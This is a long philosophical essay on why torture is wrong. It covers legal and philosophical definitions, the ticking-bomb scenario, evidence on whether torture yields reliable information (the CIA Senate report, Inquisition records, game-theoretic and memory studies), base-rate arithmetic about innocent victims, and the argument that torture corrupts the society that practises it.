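# Why Torture Is Wrong: Its Effects, the Society That Practises It, and the Victim

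## What torture is and what an explanation of its wrongness must do

Torture is the deliberate infliction of extreme suffering on a person who cannot escape or resist it. It was once an ordinary part of criminal procedure in European courts. International law now forbids it without exception, yet police, soldiers and prison staff in many countries still practise it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* entry, Seumas Miller names Cesare Beccaria's attack of 1764 as the classic case against legal torture and Jeremy Bentham's essay of 1804 as the classic utilitarian case for allowing some of it. The debate revived after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when officials, journalists and academics began to ask whether interrogators should be allowed to torture terrorists.

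Most people who argue about torture agree that it is generally wrong, but they disagree about why. Some point to its results (false information, suffering for innocent people, new enemies), others to the damage it does to the society that practises it, and others to what the torturer does to the victim. The choice of reason matters because it affects which acts count as wrong. For example, someone who objects to torture only because it produces false information has no objection when the victim tells the truth.

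### The legal definition and a philosophical one

Lawyers usually start from the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984), which came into force in 1987. Article 1 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, for a purpose. It lists obtaining information or a confession from the victim or a third person, punishing the victim for something that he or a third person did or may have done, intimidating or coercing either of them, and any reason based on discrimination. The phrase "for such purposes as" introduces the list, so other purposes can also count.

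Article 1 also limits torture to pain that a public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in. It excludes pain that comes only from lawful sanctions. The requirement of official involvement suits a treaty, which creates duties for governments, and the same article leaves room for wider definitions in national law and other treaties. According to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), lawyers widely regard the Article 1 definition as part of customary international law. But the requirement is awkward for moral purposes, because it excludes a kidnapper who burns his hostage with an iron, unless some official is complicit, even though the hostage suffers the same pain as a prisoner burned by the police.

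Miller's definition has no such limit. He defines torture as the intentional infliction of extreme physical suffering on an unwilling and defenceless person, where the torturer uses the suffering to curtail the victim's autonomy, intentionally and substantially. Autonomy is the capacity to direct one's own life by one's own decisions. The suffering must be intentional because someone who sears another person with a hot iron by accident has not tortured him. The victim must be unwilling and defenceless because it is not torture if he consented or could have prevented it. Miller adds the condition about autonomy to exclude cases like that of a woman who bites her rapist's face until the pain makes him let go. She has caused him agony against which he has no defence, but she has not tortured him. Miller also says that torturers in general curtail the victim's autonomy in order to break his will.

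The words "in general" are needed because some victims never give way. Miller cites James Finch, an Australian criminal who would not talk even when police beat him while he was handcuffed to a chair. The police tortured Finch although they failed to break him. Breaking a will can also mean different things. A thief may hold out for some hours and then tell the police where he hid the goods, losing control over one decision for a short time. Winston Smith, in George Orwell's *1984*, ends by willingly betraying the woman he loves. Miller treats this second kind of collapse as a possible endpoint of torture, and disagrees with the philosopher David Sussman, whom he reads as making it part of what torture is.

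The legal definition of torture covers mental suffering, but Miller's formula mentions only physical suffering, and he hesitates to extend it. Suppose interrogators make a prisoner listen while they give his friend electric shocks. The philosopher Michael Davis denies that they are torturing the listener, and Miller agrees. He argues that if they only pretended to shock the friend, the listener would suffer just as much, yet nobody would have tortured the friend, and so nobody would have tortured the listener either. This argument is weak because it assumes that the listener is not a victim of torture, which is the point in dispute. Miller does allow that a mock execution may well be torture, and so may covering a bound man with rats when he has a phobia of them. If so, his formula must be broadened to include some mental suffering.

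Evidence from survivors favours including mental suffering in the definition. Wolfendale (2009), in *The Myth of "Torture Lite"*, reports a study of 279 torture survivors that compared methods such as isolation and forced standing with physically violent ones. The long-term psychological effects were not substantially different. Severe traumatic stress was most closely associated with the distress and helplessness that victims had felt at the time, whether or not the method was violent. One study cannot settle a definition, but this one supports Miller's emphasis on defencelessness and counts against his restriction to physical suffering. A definition for use in moral argument should therefore include private torturers, as Miller's does, and mental suffering, as the Convention's does.

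Recent philosophical work on torture mostly concerns interrogational torture, which aims to make someone reveal information. A torturer who wants a confession has a different aim, since a false confession may serve him as well as a true one. Other torturers want to punish, to terrify or to enjoy themselves, and their victims may have nothing they can say to make it stop.

### Doing wrong and wronging someone

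An act can be wrong without wronging anybody. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Michael Thompson imagines telling a lie to a person who is prying unjustly into one's affairs. The lie may be shameful, he thinks, but the person who pried cannot complain that it wronged him. But anyone who kills Thompson's imaginary Sylvia wrongs her in particular, even if he does it to save five patients with her organs. He owed it to her not to kill her, and she had a right against him that he not do so.

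Most wrong acts have a victim. In an example from the philosopher Brendan de Kenessey (2019), someone who gleefully stamps on another person's sand castle wrongs its builder. Slavny (2025) writes in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims* that the person wronged can usually demand an explanation, an apology and compensation. Passers-by may also condemn the vandal, but he owes them no apology.

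An act can also be permissible and still wrong someone. Johann Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, separates whether someone acted wrongly from whether his act wronged anyone. He imagines an agent who can save 500,000 people from a nuclear device only by torturing the five-year-old daughter of the man who hid it. One may believe that the agent acts permissibly and still hold that he wrongs the girl. Frick thinks that some acts of torture, like some killings and rapes, wrong the victim whatever the alternatives were.

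Jeff McMahan argues in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008) that a terrorist responsible for a threat to innocent people can make himself liable to torture, meaning that he loses his right against it, if torture is a necessary and proportionate way to stop the threat. On this view, torturing him would not wrong him. Even a completely successful argument that torture is wrong because it corrupts a society would therefore leave open whether torture wrongs the terrorist himself.

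### Reasons and absolute prohibitions

Stronger reasons can outweigh a reason against an act. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason not to drive a stranger to hospital instead, but the stranger's need outweighs it. An absolute prohibition holds in all circumstances. The Convention's prohibition of torture is absolute, since Article 2 rules out war, the threat of war and every other public emergency as a justification. Whether morality also prohibits torture absolutely is a separate question. McMahan, for instance, supports an absolute legal ban but denies that morality contains one.

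Some positions on torture lie between consequentialism and absolutism. Consequentialists judge acts or rules only by how good or bad their results are. Suppose, as McMahan does in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, that the only way to prevent one innocent person from being tortured for 101 minutes is to torture a different innocent person for 100. A consequentialist could endorse this because it is the less bad result, but someone who accepts a moral constraint against torture could not. They would require the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm done, for example because it falls on more people, or because it is much worse and lasts much longer. A justification that meets this condition is a lesser-evil justification. It holds that the victim's right remains in force but is overridden by something weightier. An absolutist about torture rejects even lesser-evil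 justifications.

It follows that torture can be wrong in itself without being wrong, all things considered, in every case. Miller takes this view, holding that torture is a very great evil but that a single act of it could still be justified in an extreme emergency.

### The ticking bomb

Arguments about an absolute prohibition on torture nearly always lead to an imagined case. The police are holding a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, where it will soon kill a great many people. He refuses to say where it is, and only torture will make him tell them in time to save those people.

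The political philosopher Michael Walzer published an early version of the ticking bomb scenario in 1973, in which a political leader must decide whether to authorize the torture of a captured rebel who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Later writers made the bomb nuclear and stipulated that the prisoner certainly knows where it is. Critics object that the scenario assumes too much. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario* (2007) lists ten assumptions behind it, among them that the prisoner is a perpetrator, that he has the information, that torture will extract it in time, that no other method would, and that the situation will not often recur. Real interrogators are unlikely to be sure of all these things.

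McMahan concedes that it is hard to find actual cases in which torturing a known wrongdoer prevented a grave wrong, but he still defends the thought experiment. Invented examples can leave out the associations and details that distract our judgement in historical ones, which is why philosophers have used them at least since Plato wrote about a ring that makes its wearer invisible. The critics are right that anyone who uses the case to justify a policy must defend all ten assumptions, but McMahan is also right that we may stipulate that torture works in order to find out which objections to it would remain if it did.

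The case also has real-life parallels. Miller reproduces an account by John Blackler, a former police officer in New South Wales, of a man who stole a car on an extremely hot day with a three-year-old asleep on the back seat. He abandoned the car and, after his arrest, would not say where. Officers beat him until he told them, and they found the child dehydrated but alive. They left the beating out of their statements for the prosecution. This is one officer's story, and it involves one child rather than a city, but it includes the same guilt, urgency and refusal to speak.

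### Reach, weight and explanation

A reason against torture can be judged by its reach, its weight and its explanation, and it can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Reach is whether the reason applies to every case of torture or only to some. Weight is whether it is strong enough to forbid torture where it applies. Explanation is whether it identifies what makes torture wrong, since something bad that often accompanies torture may be a good reason to avoid it without being what makes it wrong.

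A boy wants to read his sister's diary, and his father tells him not to because she will be terribly hurt when she finds out. This reason has weight, since hurting her that badly is enough to make reading the diary wrong. But it has poor reach, because it does not apply to a boy careful enough to put the diary back exactly as he found it. It is also doubtful as an explanation, because she would be hurt by the invasion of her privacy, so the hurt seems to result from the wrong rather than explain it. If the father had instead said that every reading wears the pages a little, his reason would have applied to every case but been too weak to forbid any of them.

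If an absolute prohibition on torture rests on a single reason, that reason must apply to every case and cannot be outweighed. A general condemnation might require less of any one reason, if several reasons together covered every case.

McMahan suggests testing a proposed explanation of why torture is wrong by applying it to killing. People sometimes say, for example, that whoever tortures a torturer becomes like him. By the same reasoning, a police officer who kills a murderer because that is the only way to save the next victim would become like a murderer, and hardly anyone believes that.

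### Six cases

The reasons against torture come apart most clearly over particular cases, and six are enough to separate them.

1. Interrogators torture a man to learn where a group keeps its weapons. He is innocent and knows nothing about it.
2. Police torture a bomber who is guilty and knows where his bomb is. He tells them the truth, and they save the people it would have killed.
3. An official tortures a prisoner once and never does it again. Nobody else ever finds out.
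4. A private kidnapper tortures his hostage. The society he lives in condemns him, and its courts send him to prison.
5. A regime whose police torture prisoners as a matter of routine tortures one more. Its institutions and the habits of its officers took their present shape long ago.
6. Guards torture prisoners to punish them or to terrify others. They ask no questions and want no information.

Torturing the innocent man is the easy case, which any account ought to condemn. The guilty bomber is hard for objections based on bad results, because the information is true and the victim is not innocent, though the torture may still make enemies if word gets out. Secrecy makes an act of torture much less likely to set an example, but the act may still affect the official himself. The kidnapper's case involves no institution that his crime could corrupt, and the routine torturers may already be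 so corrupt that another act changes them little. In the guards' case, the reliability of information obtained through torture is not at issue.

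## False information, innocent victims and new enemies

Critics object that torture produces false information, harms innocent people and creates new enemies. This matters even to a defender of torture who cares nothing for a terrorist's rights, because that person still wants true answers and fewer terrorists. The objections depend on facts that evidence could in principle settle, but the evidence is uneven, partly because experiments on torture would be unethical and partly because governments that torture keep their records secret.

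### Pain as a test of truth

European courts tortured defendants mainly to make them confess. Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, argued that pain cannot test whether a confession is true. A man in agony will do whatever ends it soonest, and how long he lasts depends on his muscles and nerves, not on whether he committed the crime. Strong criminals therefore go free while courts condemn weak innocent people. Beccaria added, sarcastically, that a mathematician could solve the problem better than a judge, by calculating from an innocent man's strength and sensitivity how much pain would make him confess.

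He also argued that a guilty man who holds out under torture escapes a heavier punishment, while an innocent man either confesses and is condemned or holds out and has suffered for nothing. If criminals are generally hardier than other people, a confession might count slightly as evidence of innocence, though Beccaria did not draw that conclusion.

This is a very good argument against torturing people for confessions, but only part of it applies to interrogational torture. A prisoner can confess without knowing anything about the crime, but he has to know where a bomb is to give the right address. Beccaria did consider torture meant to uncover accomplices. He replied that a man who will falsely accuse himself will accuse others even more readily, and that accomplices usually flee when they hear of an arrest. Still, police can check a name or an address in a way they cannot check a bare confession.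 A modern critic has to explain why a prisoner who knows the truth would not tell it, or why his interrogators would not recognise it if he did.

### An interrogation as a game

The political scientist John Schiemann (2017), in *Tortured Logic*, looked for that explanation in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He accepted the assumptions of people who defend interrogational torture, that the interrogator wants information and would rather not torture, and that more pain produces more talk. He then asked whether three of their promises follow: that prisoners will reveal nearly everything they know; that interrogators will seldom torture, and will spare both the innocent and those who have already talked; and that interrogators will inflict little more pain than they need.

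The detainee in the model is one of three types. A cooperative detainee has information and will give it up if he thinks this will spare him. A resistant one has information but never gives it up, and an innocent one has none. The interrogator does not know which type she is facing, and the detainee does not know whether she is pragmatic and will stop once she has what she wants, or sadistic and will carry on regardless. She asks either an open question, such as where the safe house is, or a leading question that contains the answer. He tells her something or nothing, and she then tortures him or does not.

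The choices of the detainee and the interrogator depend on three beliefs: how likely he thinks she is to stop if he talks, how likely she thinks it is that a man who has talked has told her everything, and how likely she thinks it is that a silent man is innocent. Schiemann works through the combinations and finds eight outcomes.

| Outcome | What the detainee does | What the interrogator thinks and does |
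|---|---|---|
| Full information, no torture after he talks | Tells everything | Believes him and stops |
| Full information, surprise torture | Tells everything | Thinks he is holding back and tortures him |
| Partial information, no torture after he talks | Keeps something back | Thinks he has told everything and stops |
| Partial information, surprise torture | Keeps something back | Suspects this and tortures him |
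| Ambiguous information | Says yes to a leading question | Cannot tell whether he knows anything, but accepts the answer |
| False confirmation | Says yes to a leading question, knowing nothing | Knows he is innocent, but accepts the answer |
| No information, torture | Stays silent, expecting torture either way | Thinks he is hiding something and tortures him |
| No information, no torture | Stays silent | Thinks he may well be innocent and spares him |

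The interrogator learns everything the detainee knows only in the two outcomes with full information, and in one of them she tortures him when he has nothing left to tell. Both outcomes also require her to torture some innocent people, which the defenders of torture promised would not happen. Her threat gets a cooperative detainee to talk only if she carries it out against people who tell her nothing, and some of those people know nothing. If she spared everyone who stayed silent, a man with a secret would stay silent too.

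*Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely, models an interrogator who would do best if he could commit in advance to keep torturing a suspect he has come to think innocent, and to stop torturing a guilty one who has begun to talk. When the time comes, he has good reason to break both commitments, and suspects know it. In the model, this greatly reduces what torture can achieve, sometimes to nothing.

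Schiemann also estimates how likely the outcomes are. He treats the three beliefs as the sides of a cube and measures how much of the cube each outcome fills. Given that interrogators lose little by torturing and seldom think a detainee is innocent, full information without needless torture fills less than a quarter of the cube. Torture that its defenders would call unnecessary fills nearly half, even on assumptions that favour them. Brutality also tends to grow, because a cooperative detainee weighs the value of his secret against the pain, and the interrogator can change only the pain.

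These estimates are the weakest part of the argument, because measuring by volume assumes, without reason, that every combination of beliefs is equally common. The point about threats does not depend on them and is much stronger, but it concerns a practice in which interrogators face many prisoners of unknown type. If they already know that a particular man planted the bomb, they need not torture anyone innocent to make him take the threat seriously. The model also gives little weight to checking. An interrogator who can send a patrol within the hour to the address a prisoner gives does not have to guess whether he told the truth.

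James Mitchell, one of the psychologists who designed the CIA's methods after 2001, gave a different account of how torture works. He said that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom American officials regard as the planner of the September 11 attacks, revealed nothing while being waterboarded but talked afterwards, in ordinary questioning, to avoid another session. Laurence and Emily Alison, psychologists who study police interviews, reply in a comment published with Schiemann's article that the detainee still has to believe that talking will end the torture, and the interrogator still has to believe what the detainee says. They had observed real interrogations for many hours and had only ever seen rapport work. They had also asked defenders of coercion for recordings of it succeeding and received none. However, interrogators who torture seldom invite observers, so the lack of recordings is weak evidence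 that coercion fails.

### Stress and memory

In *Why Torture Doesn't Work* (2015), the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara disputes a point that Schiemann concedes, arguing that torture damages the memory that interrogators are trying to reach. Extreme pain, fear, cold and sleeplessness flood the brain with stress hormones. These act strongly on the hippocampus, which people need to recall events, and on the prefrontal cortex, which they need to plan and to judge what is true. Someone in this state remembers less and may produce false memories that he sincerely believes. He also learns that the pain stops while he is talking, whether or not he tells the truth. Prolonged stress may destroy memories altogether by wasting brain tissue.

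The closest evidence to an experiment comes from military training. Charles Morgan and colleagues (2004) tested about 500 American service members who had spent time in a mock prisoner-of-war camp, where some interrogations were physically rough and others were not. A day after their release, the trainees tried to pick out an interrogator from a live line-up. They succeeded about 30% of the time after a rough interrogation, compared with about 62% after the other kind.

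Training is milder than torture, so the effect of real torture could well be larger. But recognising a stranger's face is harder than remembering where one has hidden a bomb, and facts a person has known for weeks probably survive stress better than a recent impression. O'Mara's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against long interrogations about many people, dates and meetings than against a single question with a simple answer.

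### The CIA's programme

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on some of them. These included slamming detainees against walls, keeping them awake for up to 180 hours and waterboarding, which brings a bound person close to drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the most detailed public examination of the results. The committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get accurate information.

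The committee found that seven of the 39 detainees known to have undergone the techniques produced no intelligence. Others gave significant accurate information before the techniques began, or without them. Several invented stories, some about the threats the CIA ranked as most urgent. The CIA had told the White House and the Justice Department that the techniques had foiled particular plots and led to the capture of particular terrorists. The committee examined 20 of the most prominent examples and rejected them all. In some, the success was unconnected to anything a detainee had said. In the rest, the CIA already had the information from another source, or had heard it from the detainee before using the techniques. Years before the programme, the CIA had told Congress that inhumane methods "will probably result in false answers".

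The CIA (2014) replied that the programme had produced unique intelligence that helped disrupt plots, capture terrorists and save lives. It complained that the committee's staff had worked only from documents, without interviewing any of the participants. According to Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014), the agency disagreed with the committee about all but two of the 20 examples. Six Republican senators also dissented in the *Minority Views* of Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, saying they had "no doubt" that the detention programme had saved lives (quoted by the broadcaster KEYT).

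The CIA conceded part of the committee's case. It took no position on whether it could have obtained the same information by other means, which it said would remain unknowable for ever, and it admitted that it had never made a comprehensive and independent study of whether the techniques worked. This concession matters more than the dispute over the 20 examples, because government lawyers had defended the techniques on the ground that they produced information that was otherwise unavailable, and that claim is inconsistent with saying the answer is unknowable. The same uncertainty also limits what critics can claim. The committee's findings are strong evidence that the CIA never showed that torture was necessary, but they do not prove that no detainee ever told the truth because of it. Some of the best evidence no longer exists, because in 2005 the CIA destroyed its videotapes of the interrogations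 of two detainees, as the Senate Intelligence Committee records.

### Evidence that torture can extract the truth

The Spanish Inquisition, unlike the CIA, kept careful records of its torture, and they have survived. The political scientist Ron Hassner studied hundreds of its manuscripts for *Anatomy of Torture* (2022) and concluded that the inquisitors did extract reliable information. One manuscript from Toledo covers 1,046 cases between 1575 and 1610. According to *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blogger's summary of one of Hassner's articles, the inquisitors tortured 123 of these people. About 36 of them (29%) confessed, and each confession fitted what the court already knew closely enough to convict. Among those not tortured, 42% confessed. The inquisitors tortured people who had already refused to talk, so the lower rate does not show that torture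 made people less likely to confess.

Their method avoided some of the faults in Schiemann's model. They asked no leading questions, and often only told the prisoner to speak the truth. They did not tell prisoners the charges, and they sometimes spent years gathering evidence before they tortured anyone.

Violante Rodríguez belonged to a community of secret Jews in Mexico. The Inquisition arrested her in April 1595, and she refused to name anyone. Three people had denounced her before her arrest, and more did so during the nine months that followed. In January 1596 the torturers gave the rope three turns, and she incriminated five people, including her daughter. Hassner looked at who had denounced whom among twelve members of this community and found that torture had produced no new names, because other witnesses had already named the same people.

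This explains how Hassner can hold both that torture reveals truths prisoners would have kept to themselves and that it gave the inquisitors little new information. Under torture, Rodríguez said things she had not said in nine months of prison, but the court had heard them before. In an interview about the book, Hassner (2022) described torture as slow and its product as fragmentary at best. His findings therefore don't support using torture to find a bomb that will explode within hours, and in *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a summary of his publications, he writes that no case in history even remotely resembles that situation.

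Other historians trust these records less. François Soyer (2017) argues that testimony the Spanish and Portuguese Inquisitions obtained under torture was highly unreliable, and that prisoners often invented it to please their torturers. He cites an eighteenth-century Portuguese nobleman who called the Inquisition a factory that turned genuine Christians into Jews.

The disagreement is about whether matching testimony shows that it is true. Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020) reprints Hassner's description of his evidence: witnesses inside and outside the torture chamber gave corresponding accounts of people, places, events and practices. But the witnesses outside were often prisoners too, who knew they might be tortured next. Frightened prisoners may agree because they have guessed what the court wants. It is much harder to guess who fasted at whose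 house on a particular day, especially for a prisoner who has not heard the charges. Hassner's limited claim about Mexico therefore seems well supported, but Soyer's doubts may still hold for courts that had less testimony to compare.

The best-known modern example is Abdul Hakim Murad, whom police in Manila arrested in 1995 over a plot to blow up American airliners above the Pacific. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz wrote in *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) that the police tortured Murad for 67 days and that he might have revealed crucial information about the plot. The Forward's *Experts Debate 'Ticking Bomb' Torture* reports that Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor, replied by citing articles suggesting that Murad began to talk when his captors said they would hand him over to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and that most of the useful intelligence came from his computer. Dershowitz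 conceded that it was not exactly a ticking-bomb case. A 67-day interrogation is no model for one that must succeed in hours. If O'Connell is right, a threat made Murad talk when beatings had not, although such a threat works only because the prisoner fears what will follow.

Torture sometimes produces the truth. The Sydney car thief who told police where he had left a sleeping child is a small example. Critics therefore cannot say that it never does, but they can argue that torture is unreliable and usually slow, and that nobody has shown it to do better than other methods.

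### Innocent victims

The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had wrongfully held at least 26 of its 119 known detainees. It had detained one of them, whom its records called "intellectually challenged", only to put pressure on a member of his family. Two others were former CIA sources. False information can also produce innocent victims. The CIA had linked two more of the 26 to al-Qaeda solely because of a story that a detainee invented after interrogators had used its interrogation techniques on him.

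Schiemann calls these detainees innocent, but the committee found that they did not meet the legal standard for detention, which required a continuing, serious threat of violence or the planning of terrorist attacks. The CIA admitted that it had applied the wrong standard to some of them, and maintained that others would have met the right one. It also did not use its enhanced techniques on everyone it held. Other estimates of how many detainees were innocent are far higher. Darius Rejali, a historian of torture, estimated that during the Battle of Algiers the French arrested at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent. The American general who had commanded Abu Ghraib prison thought that about 90% of the people brought there for interrogation as terrorists were innocent. MERIP's *American Torture* (2009) asserts that the overwhelming majority of the people the United States held in these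 years were innocent or had no meaningful intelligence.

An innocent prisoner has great difficulty proving that he knows nothing. Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer who interrogated one of the agency's most important detainees, writes in another comment on Schiemann's article that his superiors told him the prisoner's failure to answer a question proved he was withholding the answer. When Carle objected that the man might simply not know, they accused him of having fallen in love with his detainee. The Foreign Policy Association's *Torture, Zero Dark Thirty and the Need to Confront the Past* quotes the CIA's inspector general, who recorded a similar complaint from interrogators. They thought that headquarters judged detainees by what someone in their position might or should know.

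Even careful interrogators would torture mostly innocent people if few of their prisoners knew anything. Suppose they hold 1,000 people, one of whom knows of a plot, and they have a 90% chance of picking out that person and a 5% chance of wrongly picking out each of the others. On average, they would torture about 50 of the 999 people who know nothing. The chance that any given victim knows of the plot would be about 0.9 / (0.9 + 50), or less than 2%.

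Even a method that is right 90% or 95% of the time can pick mostly the wrong people, which surprises most people. Because so many prisoners know nothing, even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong choices than the one correct choice. The share of correct choices changes greatly with the error rate and with the number of prisoners who know something.

| Prisoners who know, out of 1,000 | Wrongly chosen, among those who do not know | Tortured who know | Tortured who do not know | Share who know |
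|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | under 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 10 | about 8% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 1 | about 47% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | about 67% |

If only one prisoner has the information, interrogators who wrongly pick one in every thousand innocent people are still slightly more likely to torture the wrong person than the right one. To be 90% sure of having the right person, they could wrongly pick only one in every 10,000. Beccaria anticipated part of this argument. He wrote that since more people obey the law than break it, a person chosen for torture is more likely to have obeyed it, other things being equal.

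Other things are sometimes far from equal. In the table's last row, where one prisoner in ten knows something, two-thirds of those tortured do. When the police have caught a man driving away in the stolen car, they do not need to find him among a thousand others. The argument is powerful against a programme that sweeps up suspects but weak against torturing someone whose guilt the police have already established. An official who tortures on poor evidence also takes a reckless risk with another person, and he may act wrongly for that reason even if his prisoner turns out to be guilty.

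### New enemies

When a government tortures, the victims, their families, and strangers of the same nation or faith who learn of it may turn against that government. In 2016 Johnson, Mora and Schmidt, working at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, reported the first results of a review of the harm torture had done to the United States. They concluded that it had incited extremism in the Middle East, hindered cooperation with allies and given other governments an excuse for their own abuses. In another passage from their article, included in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *The Coming Arab Backlash*, they say that the revelations about Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo Bay spurred foreign extremists. *Does Torture Work* (Hajjar, 2016) quotes the Senate Armed Services Committee's similar conclusion in 2008 that abuse of detainees "strengthened the hand of our enemies".

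Judgements like these rest largely on what militants and officials have said about their motives, and militants have reasons to cite the grievance that wins most sympathy. Statistical studies offer another kind of evidence. James Walsh and James Piazza's *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights Reduces Terrorism* (2010) compared many countries year by year, using an index that scores each government from 0 to 8 on how far it refrains from killing, abducting or torturing people, or imprisoning them for political reasons. Governments with better scores suffered fewer terrorist attacks. Ursula Daxecker and Michael Hess's *Repression Hurts* (2013) followed terrorist groups between 1976 and 2006 and found that democratic governments that used more repression were less likely to defeat them.

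The index behind both results combines torture with murder and political imprisonment, any of which might be causing the harm. Whether abuse leads to attacks is also uncertain. Terrorist attacks lead governments to abuse prisoners, and civil war produces both attacks and abuse, so the two would tend to occur together even if torture never recruited anyone. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing abuse in one year with attacks in the next, but they cannot remove it, because a government may crack down when it expects a campaign of attacks.

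Christopher Sullivan came closer to isolating the effect of torture in *The (In)effectiveness of Torture for Combating Insurgency* (2014), a study of Guatemala's civil war. He had monthly records of violence in each municipality from 1977 to 1994. He matched places where government forces had tortured people with similar places where they had not, and compared how the number of killings changed. After torture, killings by insurgents did not consistently rise or fall, while killings by government forces rose.

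Sullivan's result is evidence against the view that torture weakens an insurgency, but it does not support the claim that torture strengthens one. His method looks for changes soon afterwards and in the same place, so it would miss some effects, such as the anger that pictures of a tortured prisoner can cause for years among people thousands of miles away. It is reasonable to conclude that governments that abuse people in many ways tend to make enemies by doing so, and that a separate contribution from torture is plausible but unproven.

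The objection also depends on publicity. If an official tortures one prisoner and is never found out, strangers have nothing to resent. But an organised programme is hard to keep secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that public revelations or pressure from host governments forced the CIA to move its detainees out of all but one of the countries where it had set up prisons.

### When the calculation favours torture

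In 2009 a contributor to E-International Relations observed that many people in the American debate who condemned the CIA's techniques as torture also insisted that torture does not work, and he wondered whether they would accept it if it did. Hassner advises critics to argue that torture is immoral rather than ineffective, because American audiences are not persuaded that it is ineffective. Critics also have a philosophical reason to follow this advice, since anyone who opposes torture only because of its results must be prepared to support it when the results are good enough.

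Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, accepted that innocent people might be tortured. In manuscripts that remained unpublished until 1973, he described two kinds of case in which torture could be right. In the first, the prisoner can certainly do something the public has an interest in his doing, such as revealing where someone is. Bentham held that this prisoner is not innocent while he refuses, because he can end his suffering at any time by complying. In the second, the prisoner can only probably do what his captors demand, but the danger if he does not is a greater evil than the suffering of a person who may turn out to be innocent. Bentham wanted good proof that the prisoner could comply, and he wanted the law to limit the kind and amount of pain. As an example, he imagined that criminals are torturing a hundred innocent people and that one captured criminal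 knows where they are. Bentham saw no reason to hesitate over torturing him.

Bentham takes the three objections seriously in these conditions. He asks for proof because he is worried about innocent victims, and he chooses information that can save people at once if it is true. In his second kind of case, however, he admits that a mistake is possible and still allows the torture.

The Australian lawyers Mirko Bagaric and Julie Clarke defended a similar view in *Not Enough Official Torture in the World?* (2005). They proposed that officials weigh five factors: whether the prisoner is a wrongdoer (W), how many lives are at risk (L), how probable it is that he has the information (P), how much time remains (T), and how likely other inquiries are to prevent the harm (O). They combined these in a formula, in which torture becomes permissible when the result passes some threshold:

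(W + L + P) ÷ (T × O)

The formula's arithmetic is poor. It adds the probability that the prisoner has the information to the number of lives at risk, so the probability hardly matters when many lives are at risk. With 1,000 lives at risk, a prisoner who certainly has the information gets almost the same score as one who has a 1% chance of having it. The score also grows without limit as the chance that other inquiries will succeed approaches zero, even if only one life is at stake.

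A consequentialist would do better to multiply the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them. The interrogators who torture 51 people to reach one who knows of a plot have a 90% chance of including him. If torture has a one-in-four chance of making him tell the truth in time, their chance of stopping the plot is 22.5%. If the plot would kill one person, they save less than a quarter of a life on average, and almost any consequentialist would condemn them. If it would kill 10,000, they save an average of 2,250 lives, or about 44 for each person they torture. A consequentialist could subtract a great many lives lost to false leads and new recruits and still approve, although at least 50 of the 51 victims know nothing.

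Critics may reply that officials always exaggerate such numbers, and that a rule against torture would have better results than letting them calculate in each case. They may be right, but this supports a general policy and doesn't change the calculation in an individual case. Bagaric and Clarke go further than Bentham's example. They think torture should normally be confined to people who share responsibility for the threat, but that officials may sometimes torture an innocent person who merely knows about it.

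Most readers will probably think it is worse to torture the 50 people who know nothing than the one who planned the attack. Pure consequentialists have trouble explaining this, because they count equal pain equally, whoever suffers it. They can say that the guilty man's pain may at least produce an answer, but this explains only why torturing the innocent is useless, while the ordinary objection is that it wrongs them.

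The case of a guilty bomber who tells the truth is even harder for anyone who relies on these three objections, at least if the police keep the torture secret. A critic who condemns the police by appeal to bad results then has to find some other harm, perhaps to the police themselves and the institutions they serve.

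## The argument that torture corrupts the society that practises it

Some critics argue that torture is wrong because it damages the institutions, habits or character of the people who practise it or let officials practise it for them. This corruption argument became prominent in France during Algeria's war of independence (1954–62), when French soldiers and police tortured prisoners on a large scale. American writers took it up again after 2001.

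Paul Teitgen, the official responsible for the police in Algiers, gave an early and very short version of this argument. In November 1956 his officers arrested a communist, Fernand Iveton, for planting a bomb in a gasworks. They believed a second bomb would soon go off elsewhere and asked Teitgen to let them torture Iveton, but he refused. In *A Savage War of Peace* (1977), the historian Alistair Horne reports that Teitgen trembled all afternoon, but the bomb did not explode. Teitgen explained that anyone who once gets into the torture business is lost. He did not claim that Iveton would lie or knew nothing, so his reason would have been just as good if torture had found a bomb, although his relief suggests that the outcome also mattered to him.

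### Later damage and present damage

Torture might corrupt a society in two ways that writers often fail to distinguish. Suppose a family keeps a servant locked in the cellar. A visitor might object that the children will grow up cruel and that the parents will have to lie to the neighbours. This objection is causal, because it concerns what the imprisonment will lead to. The visitor might also object that keeping a prisoner already makes them a worse family, even if the children never find out and the neighbours never ask. This objection can be called constitutive, because it concerns what the family already is.

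In its causal form, the corruption argument is a set of predictions. Officials who torture in an emergency will go on to torture in ordinary cases. The state will have to train torturers and hide what they do, and its officials will learn that they can ignore the law whenever they think the matter is important enough. These predictions may be false, so the argument needs evidence. It also resembles the objections from bad results, since a consequentialist can weigh this damage too against the lives that torture might save.

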